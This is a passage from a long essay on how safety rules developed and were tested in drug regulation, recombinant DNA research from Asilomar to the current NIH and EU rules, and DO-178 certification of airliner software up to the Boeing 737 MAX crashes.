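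Even the final figure of a third partly reflects missing evidence. The panels relied on company data, published papers and their members' own experience, and most of the old studies were very poor. Robert Temple, who joined the FDA in 1972, called them "inadequate beyond belief". Some companies may have found it cheaper to drop a small product than to pay for a trial, so some useful drugs may have disappeared. But missing evidence is unlikely to explain the whole figure. Under a law that required evidence only of safety, doctors had prescribed hundreds of drugs for years without noticing that they did not work.

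### What the 1962 law cost

The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known criticism of the 1962 law in 1973. He observed that the number of drugs with a new active ingredient reaching the US market each year had fallen by more than half. He used the pattern before 1962 to estimate how many would have appeared without the law, and blamed the law for the shortfall. He also tried to work out how much money patients had been wasting on useless drugs. He reasoned that if doctors had been prescribing new drugs that did not work, they would have found out and sales would have fallen after the first few years, but he saw little sign of that. He concluded that patients had lost far more from missing out on good drugs than they had saved by avoiding bad ones.

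Much of this depends on whether doctors can tell from their own patients that a drug works, and the review of older drugs is evidence that they often could not. The fall in new drugs is harder to dismiss. Critics replied that it had started before 1962 and had also happened in countries with looser laws, perhaps because chemists had already found the easy drugs. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain to separate the effect of the American rules from the wider decline. During the 1960s, new drugs per research dollar fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. On these figures, the American rules caused part of the decline, but a good part of it would have happened without them.

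For years Americans waited longer than Europeans for certain medicines, a delay known as the "drug lag", partly because of slow paperwork. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, in return for deadlines. The FDA says the argument over the lag then died down. The agency has an interest in saying so, but reviews did become much faster without Congress giving up the requirement for controlled trials.

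In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, written for a Microsoft series on testing AI, Benamouzig and Carpenter argue that drug research and drug regulation developed together. Companies run so many trials because they cannot sell a drug without them. Scientists had invented the controlled trial before 1962, but that year's law made it standard practice. It is therefore too simple to say that the science came first and the rules followed.

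### The retreat from compulsory animal tests

The 1962 law did not strictly require animal tests, but it let the FDA require them, and the agency did. By the 1970s it generally expected companies to test drugs for long-term use on two species throughout the animals' lives, at the highest dose they could tolerate. *A History of Regulatory Animal Testing* (2022) traces these demands to the sulfanilamide and thalidomide disasters, after which legislators believed that enough animal testing would prevent another. Its abstract also cites a lawsuit in which the company Vanda objected to a nine-month dog study that the FDA wanted before longer trials in people. A federal court sided with the FDA in 2020.

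At the end of 2022, Congress passed the FDA Modernization Act 2.0, which replaced the law's reference to "preclinical tests (including tests on animals)" with "nonclinical tests". These can be animal studies, but they can also be tests on human cells, miniature organs on chips, or computer models. In April 2025 the FDA announced that it wanted animal studies to become the exception in safety testing within three to five years, starting with monoclonal antibodies, laboratory-made versions of the proteins Ehrlich was measuring. In December 2025 it proposed dropping or shortening six-month monkey studies for many of these antibodies.

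Antibodies are a sensible place to start because many of them act only on human molecules, or act differently on animal ones. In 2006, six healthy men in London received the antibody TGN1412 at a dose about 500 times smaller than one monkeys had tolerated, and all six ended up in intensive care with organ failure.

About nine in ten drugs that pass animal tests later fail in people. Supporters of the change often cite this, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds, because many of those drugs fail for lack of benefit and because the figure leaves out the poisonous drugs that were dropped after animal tests, before any person took them. A better comparison would use drugs whose effects on people are already known and see whether animals or the new methods predict those effects more accurately. Researchers have started to do this for some kinds of harm, such as liver damage, but many of the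 animal tests have never been checked this way.

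## Recombinant DNA rules of 1976, where expert judgement came before experiment

Congress passed its drug laws after people had died, but biologists began asking for rules on recombinant DNA in 1973, when it had harmed nobody and the likelihood of harm was unknown. A committee wrote the rules by judging which experiments sounded most dangerous, and researchers did most of the testing of those judgements afterwards.

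### What biologists could do and what they feared

Bacteria keep some of their genes on plasmids, small rings of DNA that they copy and can sometimes pass to neighbouring bacteria. By the early 1970s biochemists had found restriction enzymes, proteins that cut DNA at particular points. A researcher could cut open a plasmid, join in a piece of DNA from another species, and put the ring back into a bacterium. The bacterium and its descendants then copied the foreign piece along with their own DNA. Biologists call this cloning a gene. Most of them did it in K-12, a laboratory strain of the human gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. The strain came from a patient at Stanford Hospital in the 1920s.

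In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to clone genes from SV40 in *E. coli*. SV40 is a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and it had contaminated some lots of early polio vaccine. When Mertz described the plan at a summer course, her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. He worried that a gut bacterium carrying cancer genes might leave the laboratory inside a researcher and spread to other people. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), Berg saw no real danger at first, but Mertz, who had not seriously considered the risk before, gave up the experiment.

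By 1975 biologists understood the technique of recombining DNA well but knew very little about the harm it might do. They could cut and join DNA reliably, and they had shown that bacteria would copy and use an animal's genes. They did not know whether E. coli K-12 carrying a foreign gene could settle in a person's gut, pass the gene to hardier bacteria or make anyone ill. Few of them had studied infection. Fredrickson recalls that many molecular biologists had only rudimentary training in handling dangerous microbes. They worked with viruses on open tables and sucked cultures into glass tubes by mouth, with a cotton plug to keep the liquid out of their mouths.

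### From a letter to Asilomar

In June 1973 biologists at a conference in New Hampshire heard that researchers had joined two plasmids carrying resistance to different antibiotics. They voted to write to the US National Academy of Sciences, which asked Berg to form a committee. Its members included several inventors of the technique. In July 1974 they published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until someone had evaluated the hazards better. One was giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other was cloning DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research in the United States, to set up a committee to write guidelines.

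Nobody could enforce the pause, but scientists largely kept to it. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, scientists in no other field had ever agreed to such a pause. The pause also caused suspicion. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, quote a Swiss biologist who had heard that the Americans were asking others to stop while probably carrying on themselves.

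About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how to restart the research. They were open about how little they knew. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) wrote in *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that "it is this ignorance that has compelled us" to be cautious. Their main principle was that the strength of containment should match the estimated risk, and they admitted that the estimates would be intuitive at first.

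The participants sorted experiments into minimal, low, moderate and high risk, largely by where the DNA came from. If two bacteria already swapped genes in nature, joining their DNA in a laboratory probably added little danger. DNA from warm-blooded animals worried them more, and primate DNA most of all, because it seemed more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. This reasoning was sensible, but nobody had tested whether DNA from species closer to humans was more dangerous. They also agreed that some experiments should wait, including cloning toxin genes, using DNA from highly dangerous microbes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

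### The containment levels

The NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) turned these recommendations into detailed rules, settling its third and last draft in December 1975 at La Jolla, California. Donald Fredrickson, then director of the NIH, wrote in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the committee had succeeded in "scaling conjectural hazards by parliamentary procedure". In other words, the members voted on how dangerous each kind of experiment was.

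After a public hearing, Fredrickson issued the Guidelines on 23 June 1976. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. They kept four levels of physical containment, now called P1 to P4:

- **P1** was an ordinary laboratory where people followed good hygiene.
- **P2** added limits on who could come in and safety cabinets for work that throws fine droplets into the air.
- **P3** also kept the air pressure lower than outside, so that air leaked in and not out.
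- **P4** was for the most dangerous microbes. It had air locks, showers and changes of clothing, and staff had to treat the waste and exhaust air before releasing them.

Biological containment was a separate safeguard that relied on bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. Ordinary E. coli K-12 counted as EK1, the lowest level. For EK2, a researcher had to show in laboratory tests that no more than one in 100 million bacteria would preserve the foreign DNA under natural conditions. EK3 required confirmation in animals or people. The best-known EK2 strain, built by Roy Curtiss in Alabama, died in bile and could not make its cell wall without a chemical the researcher supplied.

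Each experiment required a combination of laboratory containment (P) and biological containment (EK). Cloning random fragments of mouse DNA required a P3 laboratory and EK2 bacteria. Monkey or human DNA generally required P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3. A weaker bacterium could therefore make up for a less secure laboratory, as the Asilomar scientists had suggested.

The EK2 limit was a numerical performance rule that laboratories could check, but it covered only escape. Nobody had measured whether a bacterium that escaped with a piece of mouse DNA would cause harm, so the committee had to vote without that evidence.

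Fredrickson acknowledged that the committee had lacked experts on infections, who had a better idea of how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic. He also acknowledged that the NIH had promised frequent revisions without setting a procedure for making them, and that its staff had no discretion to make small changes. He was writing about his own agency's work, which makes these admissions more believable than his complaints about its opponents.

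### Who had to obey

The Guidelines applied to the NIH's own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors (NIH, 1976). The agency planned to send copies to all of its roughly 25,000 grantees and contractors. Other federal agencies soon agreed to apply the same rules to research they funded. Companies using their own money did not have to follow the rules, but Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, reports that most chose to comply.

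The penalty was the loss of a grant. In 1981 the NIH withdrew funding from Martin Cline, a doctor in Los Angeles who had tried recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without approval. Enforcement was not always so firm. Yi points out that researchers in San Francisco broke the rules while racing to clone the insulin gene, and he doubts that anyone effectively controlled the technique during that race.

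Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, went further. After heated public hearings in 1976 and a review by a board of local residents, the city council passed an ordinance in February 1977 that made the NIH rules, with some additions, compulsory for everyone doing this research in the city, including private companies, which had no such legal duty in most other towns.

Britain began with a more flexible system. In 1976 a government working party recommended that a national body, the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, should judge experiments case by case. Its members included representatives of laboratory workers and the public as well as scientists. In 1978 the government made regulations under its workplace safety law requiring anyone who planned genetic manipulation to notify the group and the Health and Safety Executive. The requirement applied to universities and companies,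 and breaking it was an offence, but the containment advice they received in response was not itself law.

Members of the US Congress also tried to pass rules that covered everybody, introducing twelve bills in 1977 and 1978. These ranged from a complete ban until someone had assessed the risks to licences for laboratories. Two of the bills got through committee, but neither chamber voted on any of them. Fredrickson attributes this to strong appeals from scientists, some of whom had called for the pause in 1974 and had since changed their minds about the danger. The only national rule in the United States therefore remained a condition of federal funding.

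### What the tests found

Some evidence on K-12 existed before the Guidelines. In 1975 the British bacteriologist E. S. Anderson had volunteers swallow large numbers of the bacteria, which disappeared from their guts within days. In June 1977 the NIH held a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, where specialists in gut infections reviewed the old and new evidence. They concluded that inserting foreign DNA could not turn K-12 into an epidemic germ.

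The Falmouth conclusion was only about epidemics. K-12 might still pass a plasmid to a hardier strain before dying, or a laboratory worker might fall ill without infecting anyone else. Experts had also inferred the conclusion from other experiments, since nobody had yet put a dangerous gene into K-12 and exposed an animal to it.

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, virologists at the NIH, designed an experiment to do this. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice easily and can cause tumours in them. If Pollack's fear about SV40 was right, mice should catch polyoma from bacteria carrying its genes. Their group cloned the virus's DNA in K-12, fed and injected mice with the bacteria, and tested the animals' blood for antibodies, which would show that the virus had infected them. They also tested the cloned DNA without the bacteria.

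When the cloned DNA contained a single copy of the virus's genes, no mouse became infected. The researchers also tried a more dangerous arrangement, dimers, which are two copies joined end to end. Polyoma's DNA is a ring, which must be cut open to insert it into a plasmid. A dimer still contains one uninterrupted set of genes, which can come loose and close into a ring again. Even so, dimers were at least ten million times less infectious than the virus itself.

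The European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO) ran a similar test on mouse cells in the laboratory. According to Cassata and de Chadarevian, none of the recombinants was as infective as polyoma's own DNA, and most were much less so. EMBO's scientists had an interest in this result, since they wanted looser rules and had described the American Guidelines as "the upper limit of stringency necessary" before testing anything. But the two groups worked separately and got compatible answers. The larger limitation is that both groups studied only one virus, so their results do not show what would happen if bacteria in the gut made a toxin or a hormone.

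The experiment was hard to carry out. The 1976 Guidelines required the NIH to use its highest level of containment, although the experiment was meant to test whether that level was necessary. Opponents went to court in May 1977 to block the study, and a judge did not reject their request until March 1978. Rowe and Martin's group published the results in 1979.

### Revising the rules, 1977 to 1982

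The RAC started rewriting the Guidelines in January 1977, six months after they came out. With no agreed procedure for revising them, the work took two years. Lawyers and environmental groups argued about how the NIH should consult the public, and the 1976 text stayed almost unchanged for most of that time.

Meanwhile, European laboratories moved ahead. In France, researchers cloned fragments of adenovirus, a cause of colds, in a P3 laboratory when American researchers would have needed P4. An EMBO official described such differences at an NIH hearing in December 1977, and *The New York Times* reported the testimony. The next month, virologists from both sides of the Atlantic met at Ascot in England. They concluded that cloned viral DNA was no more dangerous than the virus it came from, and usually less so.

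The new Guidelines took effect on 2 January 1979. They exempted many experiments and lowered containment for others. Anyone could now propose a change. The NIH had to publish each proposal at least 30 days before the RAC discussed it in public, and the director made the final decision. The new text also shifted the burden of proof towards people who wanted special precautions, whereas American drug law was putting it on the company. Because Rowe and Martin had not yet published, this first large relaxation rested mainly on expert judgement, as the 1976 rules had, though the experts now included people who knew about infections.

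In January 1980 the NIH lowered the physical containment it required for many experiments with K-12, and many researchers no longer had to send it details of their work. In July 1981 it exempted K-12 and a few other hosts altogether. Johnson estimates that about 80 percent of recombinant DNA studies used K-12, so most of the research was exempt five years after the 1976 rules.

Some scientists wanted to loosen the rules further. In April 1981, before the K-12 exemption came out, the RAC discussed a proposal from Allan Campbell and David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, to make the Guidelines a voluntary code with no penalties. The committee considered several versions, and in February 1982 it voted 17 to 3 for an alternative from the biologist Susan Gottesman that kept the rules mandatory for institutions with NIH money. The rules had become much lighter by then, so keeping them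 imposed little burden. A voluntary code might also have encouraged more cities to write their own laws, which the NIH had feared since 1976.

### Was it an overreaction?

Many scientists came to regard the episode as a waste. The Guidelines slowed research for years over a danger that turned out to be very small for K-12. EMBO's sister laboratory in Heidelberg built a high-security facility that was obsolete soon after it was finished. Even Fredrickson, who thought the initial caution was honourable, wrote that people might one day see the affair as a "social aberration".

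In 1974 nobody had tested the technique's risks, and a gut bacterium carrying a cancer gene could have been very hard to get rid of. The rules also gave molecular biologists a reason to do the tests. Without the limits, few of them would have spent two years showing that the bacterium they used was harmless. EMBO's Charles Weissmann told the NIH in February 1976 that risk experiments were urgent because the limits were tightening on so little evidence.

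However, much of the relevant evidence was available earlier. Infection specialists could have told the Asilomar organisers a good deal about K-12 in 1975, and Anderson's volunteers had swallowed K-12 a year before the Guidelines appeared. The case for a pause in 1974 is therefore much stronger than the case for leaving strict rules unchanged until 1979. But the tests gave no reason to relax the rules on toxin genes or highly dangerous microbes, and the RAC kept more control over those.

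No one can tell whether the Guidelines prevented any harm. There was no epidemic, but if the risk from K-12 was close to zero, there would have been none without the Guidelines either. A drug regulator can compare deaths among treated and untreated patients, but in this case there were no accidents to count and no group of laboratories working without precautions to serve as a comparison.

Other critics think Asilomar dealt with the wrong risks, or too few. Yi describes complaints that the participants reduced the question to laboratory accidents and left out ethics, commerce and the people the technology might affect. Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, and Berg knew about the effort. The narrow scope helped the scientists agree in a few days, and a committee on containment was not obviously competent to decide who should own genes.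 But the narrow scope also meant that a finding about K-12 could seem to settle the whole debate.

Weapons are the clearest example of a risk that nobody handled well. In June 1982 the RAC decided not to prohibit the use of recombinant DNA for biological weapons, because a 1972 treaty already banned them. The Soviet Union had signed that treaty but was secretly running a large weapons programme that used genetic engineering. A ban in American grant conditions would not have stopped that programme, but the committee's confidence in the treaty was misplaced.

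### The American and European rules in 2026

The NIH Guidelines are still in force after 50 years, but their requirements for most experiments have changed almost completely. Their title is now longer and includes synthetic DNA and RNA. They remain a condition of NIH funding, and local biosafety committees do most of the reviewing.

A draft policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), issued in August, may soon replace the Guidelines. The comment period ended on 19 October, and the Guidelines apply until the NIH issues a final version. According to a comparison by NIH (2026), the Guidelines now cover research that uses recombinant or synthetic DNA or RNA. The new policy would also cover toxins and natural microbes that cause disease in humans, but would no longer cover genetically modified plants. Committees could let one member approve some low-risk work. The policy would apply to all such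 research at any institution that receives NIH money, but it still would not apply to companies without NIH funding.

European law applies to everyone, regardless of who funds the work. Since 1990 the EU has had one directive on genetically modified microorganisms in laboratories and factories and another on releasing modified organisms into the environment, both now replaced by newer versions. Laboratories and factories must assess the risk of their work, place it in one of four classes and use matching containment, much as the Asilomar scientists proposed. Anyone who wants to plant or sell a modified crop needs authorisation first.

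How strictly the release law treats an organism depends heavily on the method used to change it. Breeders have long used radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations in a plant's DNA, and the law exempts these methods because of their long safety record. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that newer gene-editing methods are not exempt. A plant with one small, deliberate edit could therefore face much stricter rules than a plant with thousands of random mutations.

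In June 2026 the EU changed this for plants. According to the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026), the new regulation creates two categories. Category 1 plants are equivalent to ones that could arise naturally or through conventional breeding, and they are exempt from the law on modified organisms once authorities have verified the equivalence. Category 2 plants stay under that law, with some adaptations. The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026, but the European Commission says it will apply only from 17 July 2028, so the old rules cover all these plants until then. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2024), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, note that the regulation creates no similar route for farm animals or microorganisms, so an edited bacterium will remain under the older law even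 after 2028.

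## Aviation software since 1982, where checks on process replaced measured failure rates

Biologists settled much of the argument over recombinant DNA within five years by running experiments, but nobody has done the same for the software that flies airliners. Regulators had a numerical target for that software but no practical way to find out whether a program met it. So they accepted rules on how engineers should plan, document and test their code, and rules of that kind have lasted for more than forty years.

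### The one-in-a-billion target

Since 1970 the main US safety rule for the systems of large aircraft, section 25.1309, has required that any failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing be "extremely improbable". In its guidance, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) interprets this as a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. European regulators use the same figure.

Regulators derived the limit from accident records. Large aircraft had been having roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of those came from faults in the aircraft's systems, or one per ten million hours. The regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred kinds of system failure that could destroy it, and gave each an equal share, or one per billion flight hours. The figure of a hundred was arbitrary, but the resulting limit is not absurdly strict. Littlewood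 and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a one in ten chance of suffering any given failure of this kind.

For parts that wear out, an engineer can show that a design meets the target without testing it for a billion hours. Suppose a pump's maker has run many pumps until they broke and found that a pump fails once in 10,000 hours. If an aircraft has three of these pumps and needs only one, and the pumps fail independently, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a trillion hours. Engineers try to make the failures independent by keeping the pumps apart and giving them separate power supplies.

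Measured failure rates do not work for software, which has no parts to wear out. Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that a program's faults are present from the first day and appear when particular inputs arrive. Three computers running the same program will make the same mistake at the same moment, so multiplying their failure rates is meaningless. Safety margins don't carry over to software either. A wing that has withstood one and a half times the heaviest expected load can be trusted with lighter loads, but a program that works at 10,000 and 12,000 feet may still fail at 11,000.

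### Why nobody can test for it

The obvious alternative to checking the process is to run the program for a long time and count the failures. If it fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still plausible after a run with no failures. Then λn is the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. So after n hours with no failures, an engineer can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than about 3/n per hour.

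Running a program for 3,000 hours without a failure shows that its failure rate is no worse than one in 1,000 hours. Showing a rate of one in a billion hours would take 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take 340 years, and if one of them failed, the engineers would have to fix the program and largely start again, because a fix can introduce a new fault.

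Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, did a similar calculation for a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A single computer that just met this target would run for more than 1.1 million years on average before it failed. With 10,000 computers running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

Engineers can also record how quickly failures become rarer as they remove faults, and extrapolate to predict later reliability. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a military-style command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause failures most often turn up first, leaving those that rarely cause them. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

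Computers are much faster than they were in 1993, so a company can simulate far more flying. Littlewood and Strigini, returning to the subject after twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), accept that this has helped. But a billion simulated hours are only as trustworthy as the simulator and the program that checks the answers, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to trust those to the same degree.

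### DO-178 and its legal status

In May 1980 the RTCA, a US non-profit body whose volunteer committees write aviation standards, formed a committee on software for digital avionics. The RTCA published DO-178, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, around the end of 1981. The FAA recognised it in September 1982 in the one-page *Advisory Circular 20-115*. Companies could follow DO-178 as "a means, but not the only means" of getting approval for equipment containing software.

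DO-178 was therefore an acceptable means of compliance. The FAA's current notice, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), is not a regulation, but a company that chooses the method must follow it in all applicable respects. In Europe, EUROCAE publishes the same standard as ED-12. Under *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, from the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, a company that prefers another method must show that it gives an equivalent level of software safety. In practice the industry uses DO-178/ED-12 as its one standard.

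The first version was vague. *Object-oriented Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification* (Elliott, 2011), a set of slides by a Boeing engineer, describes it as a collection of best practices with three tiers (critical, essential and non-essential) and no specific objectives. Companies were supposed to meet its intent, but nobody was sure which documents the authorities wanted to see. People soon agreed that it needed revising.

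DO-178A followed in 1985, with much stricter requirements for recording the process. Many companies were then writing avionics software for the first time, and according to Elliott, entire projects failed because applicants and officials could not agree on what the standard required. DO-178B, published in December 1992, replaced the tiers with five levels based on the worst effect a failure could have. DO-178C, published in December 2011, kept the levels and added supplements on newer programming methods. RTCA confirms that it is still the current version.

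| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives in DO-178C | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: the aircraft may crash | 71 | Each condition must affect the outcome on its own |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to some people | 69 | Each decision must come out both true and false |
| C | Major: a significant problem, but nobody dies | 62 | Each statement must run |
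| D | Minor: for example, a change of route | 26 | No requirement |
| E | None | 0 | No requirement |

Most of the objectives concern records, and none sets a failure rate. A developer has to write requirements, trace every piece of code back to a requirement, review the code, test it against the requirements, control changes, and keep evidence of all this for the authorities. At the higher levels, someone other than the author has to do many of the checks.

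### Four tests for three conditions

Structural coverage, or how much of the code the tests have exercised, is the closest thing to a measurement in DO-178. The level A version is called "modified condition/decision coverage".

Suppose that an aircraft's software may unlock the thrust reversers, which slow it after landing, if A and (B or C) is true. A means that the pilot has pulled the lever, B that the left wheels are on the ground, and C that the right wheels are. Three conditions that can each be true or false give eight combinations. The level A rule requires only enough tests to show that changing each condition, while the others stay the same, can change the result. Four are enough:

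| Test | A: lever pulled | B: left wheels down | C: right wheels down | Reversers unlock? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Yes |
| 2 | False | True | False | No |
| 3 | True | False | False | No |
| 4 | True | False | True | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, while trying every combination takes 2 to the power n. With 20 conditions, the minimum is 21 tests instead of more than a million.

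Running fewer tests can let errors through. None of the four tests has both sets of wheels on the ground. If the programmer had mistakenly written "B or C but not both", the reversers would stay locked after every normal landing, but all four tests would pass. A real project would almost certainly catch this, because engineers must first write tests from the requirements, and one of those would be a normal landing. They then measure coverage to find code that those tests never reached.

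But coverage cannot reveal a bad requirement. In 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in Warsaw in heavy rain and touched down on one side first. Its reversers would not deploy until sensors detected weight on the landing gear on both sides, which took about nine seconds. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died. The logic was meant to stop reversers opening in the air, and it worked as designed.

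Two teams measuring the coverage of the same tests should get nearly the same answer. But nobody has shown how much coverage lowers the rate of dangerous failures, so it is a proxy without the validation that toxicologists or drug regulators would ask for. Elliott objects that DO-178B lists this coverage technique as if it were an objective, which leaves companies no practical way to propose a better technique.

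### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Having separate teams write different programs from the same specification, and having the computers take a majority vote, seemed to let engineers multiply failure probabilities again. A mistake by one team should not matter, because the other programs would outvote it. Butler and Finelli give the example of three programs that run once a second and each fail once in a million runs. If their failures are independent, two will be wrong together only about once in 100 million hours. If they are not, the system could fail as often as once in 100 hours.

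In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were told not to discuss it with each other. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 randomly generated tests, then ran it through a million more.

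Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have led to about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The students had made the same mistakes separately. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid in pure geometry but gives wrong answers when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line with the reference point in the middle. Some parts of the problem were harder, and students made mistakes in the same places. Being on opposite sides of the country made no difference, since all the shared faults the researchers first analysed involved programs from both universities.

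These were students writing programs of at most about 1,000 lines, for one problem, and Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not extend to others. They also said it showed only that voting gains less than the theory predicts, not that voting is useless. Supporters of the method attacked the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of describing it inaccurately. Other experiments also found shared failures. In a follow-up study of the faults, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that small changes in the teams' working conditions would do little to prevent them.

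Using different programs for the same task is still useful when the aircraft has a safe fallback if they disagree. The Airbus A310 had two programs controlling its slats and flaps, and if they differed for too long, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. This requires the programs to disagree when one is wrong, but neither has to be extremely reliable. Cost used to limit the approach, but people have begun generating many versions of a program again now that language models write code cheaply, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Someone would have to measure whether models trained on much the same code make more varied mistakes than 27 students did.

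### The argument over giving up the number

The people who wrote DO-178 considered a numerical requirement. In an explanation from the 1980s, quoted by Littlewood and Strigini, they said they had looked at ways of estimating how likely errors were to remain after checking, and trusted none of them enough to base certification on. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a similar statement from DO-178C about predicting reliability from data on a program's development.

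Littlewood and Strigini summarized this position harshly, saying that a very low failure probability is required but nobody can prove it, so officials will use some other, insufficient method. They thought the FAA's guidance was inconsistent because it calculated the risk from pumps but not from software. Their main alternative was to design systems that did not need such reliable software. British nuclear guidelines, for instance, told designers never to assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant needed other protection as well.

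By 2011 other people were using the same argument to defend DO-178. They said the committee was right not to ask for a failure rate of one in a billion, since nobody can demonstrate it. Both conclusions are consistent with the mathematics, and I think the defenders are right that a number nobody can check would have been worse than none, because it would have rewarded whoever made the most optimistic assumptions. But Littlewood and Strigini also complained that in twenty years the industry had collected little hard evidence on whether its recommended practices worked, or even on how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. The defenders' argument doesn't answer this complaint, because the industry could have done those studies without being able to measure the final failure rate.

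### Why have the rules lasted?

The legal arrangement of 1982 is still in place, and regulators still judge software by the process used to develop it. The requirements have grown from three loose tiers to 71 objectives for the most critical software. The FAA also deliberately allows old versions of the standard to remain in use. Under its 2017 notice, a company can reuse software approved under the original DO-178 in a new aircraft if the software's service history is acceptable and its level is high enough. Replacing code that has flown safely for decades could easily reduce safety.

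Defenders usually point out that investigators have not blamed fatal airliner crashes on code that departed from its requirements. This service record is evidence, but the 3/n bound applies to it too. The most widely used airliner families have each flown roughly 300 million hours. If the software in one of them had never caused a catastrophe in that time, the upper bound on its rate would be about one per 100 million hours, ten times the target rate. Even that bound assumes the software stayed the same, which it did not.

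There is also no control group of aircraft with less carefully written software to compare the record with. Fatal accidents have become much rarer since 1982, but better engines, pilot training and ground-proximity warnings also contributed.

Accident investigation probably deserves much of the credit. In October 2008 the computers of a Qantas Airbus A330 twice pitched it nose-down over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. Australian investigators traced this to a faulty unit that sent false spikes in the data on the angle between the wings and the airflow. The flight-control program could filter out nearly all such spikes, but not two that arrived 1.2 seconds apart. This was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours. No feasible test programme would have been likely to find that combination, but once it had happened, Airbus could correct every aircraft of the type.

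Conservative design also helps. Manufacturers tend to change working systems in small steps, keep critical functions separate and leave pilots a way to take over. Littlewood and Strigini list these practices among the few things that make software easier to trust, but warn that they do not establish a numerical failure rate. Luck may therefore have played some part, though there is no way to say how much.

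### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing derived the 737 MAX from an aircraft with decades of service. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, which made the nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. Boeing added a software function, MCAS, that moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed it too high relative to the airflow. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

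In October 2018 a sensor on a Lion Air flight gave false readings, and in March 2019 one failed on an Ethiopian Airlines flight soon after take-off. In both cases MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the crew lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people. The code did what Boeing's requirements specified, so more tests against those requirements would not have helped.

The error came earlier, in the safety assessment. Boeing had rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", not catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within seconds. Its simulator tests left out the other alarms that a bad sensor sets off. In the real flights, the crews faced several warnings at once. The "major" rating allowed MCAS to depend on one sensor. During development Boeing also increased how far MCAS could move the tail at one time from 0.6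 to 2.5 degrees, but some safety documents it had given the FAA still contained the smaller figure.

The one-in-a-billion rule did not protect against this, because it applies in full only to failures classified as catastrophic. If a sensor failure is classified as less severe than it is, its probability calculation could be sound and still be held to too lenient a limit. The strictness of the software checks depends on the same classification, so a mistake there weakens both safeguards.

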